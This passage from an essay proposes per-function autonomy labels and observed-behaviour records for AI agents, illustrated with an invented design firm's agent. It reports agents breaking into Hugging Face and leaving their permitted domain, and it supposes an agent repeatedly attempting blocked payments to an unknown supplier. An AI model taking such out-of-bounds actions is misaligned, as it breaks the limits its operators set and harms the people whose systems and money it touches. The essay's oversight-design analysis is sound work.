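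Under the SAE rules, a level reflects a feature's declared design, so a single failure does not change it. A similar rule would be sensible for agents, since otherwise their labels would change with every mistake. But people would then need a separate record of observed behaviour, showing how often an agent has left its domain. Developers can compile one from their logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, according to its head of safeguards. That search was retrospective, and Anthropic was checking its own product.

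In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour. It also announced a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose penalties (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). Infobae notes that the government's statement does not define when a model is out of control.

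A published domain could partly define what a developer must report, because any action outside it would count. But having to report every departure would give developers a reason to declare as wide a domain as possible, whereas a carmaker can raise a feature's level by narrowing its domain. If an agent had permission to "use any online source", its developer would have few departures to report. The regulator would therefore have to review the declared domain as well as the reports.

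### One office agent, four functions

An invented example shows what a label built from these lessons might look like. A design firm with 12 employees uses one agent for four kinds of work.

| Function | What a person does | Permitted domain | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising files | Asks for a summary and reads it | Project folders, without permission to change them | The reader, who checks the original |
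| Arranging meetings | Steps in only if the agent finds no free time | The 12 employees' calendars, in working hours | Software, which restores the earlier calendar |
| Emailing clients | Approves each message | Current clients, using only files from that client's folder | The account manager, who sends a correction |
| Paying invoices | Sets the limits and decides about anything outside them | Known suppliers, up to €500 per invoice, to bank details that the bookkeeper entered | The bookkeeper, who asks the supplier or the bank to return the money |

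On Reavis's scale, summarising is at Level 0 because the agent only informs people. Emailing is at Level 1, and arranging meetings and paying invoices are both at Level 3. If the firm had to give the whole agent one level, every choice would mislead someone:

- The highest level, 3, suggests that emails go to clients without approval.
- The lowest, 0, suggests that the agent cannot spend money.
- The mean, 1.75, is not a level and assumes equal steps.
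- The midpoint of the two middle values, 1 and 3, is Level 2, where a person approves a whole plan. Nobody does that for any of the four functions.

Even a separate level for each function doesn't show how much harm a mistake can do. Meetings and payments share a level, but software can restore a calendar in seconds, while money sent to the wrong supplier may never come back. If the firm raises the limit from €500 to €5,000, the largest possible mistake on one invoice grows tenfold, but the level stays the same. The limit per invoice also doesn't cap the total. An agent that wrongly pays 40 invoices of €500 before anyone notices has spent €20,000, so the domain should include a daily maximum.

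Some entries in the domain column are needed because one function can affect another. The agent may read all the project folders to write summaries, so the email function needs its own rule to keep one client's fees out of a message to another client. The rule about bank details protects the firm against a fake supplier email that gives a new account number. The agent can read that email, but it cannot pay into the new account until the bookkeeper has entered the account details.

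Outsiders could also use the profile to check the agent against official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where it deals with outside services or other users. The email function meets this recommendation, but the payment function does not. The label "Level 3" alone would not show which of the agent's actions to worry about.

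The profile's drawback is that it has 12 entries instead of one number and can easily grow. If the account manager decides that appointment confirmations no longer need approval, the firm has to split the email row in two. The firm can keep the table manageable by merging functions when the person's role, the domain and the failure handler are the same. Two agents will still be hard to rank by their profiles, for the same reason that so few driving features can be ranked by level and domain together.

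All 12 entries describe the design, so the firm should also record beside them what happens in each row. For payments, this might include the number of invoices paid, the errors found later and the attempts the software blocked. Six blocked attempts in a month to pay an unknown supplier would mean the limit was working, but the bookkeeper should still find out why the agent kept trying.
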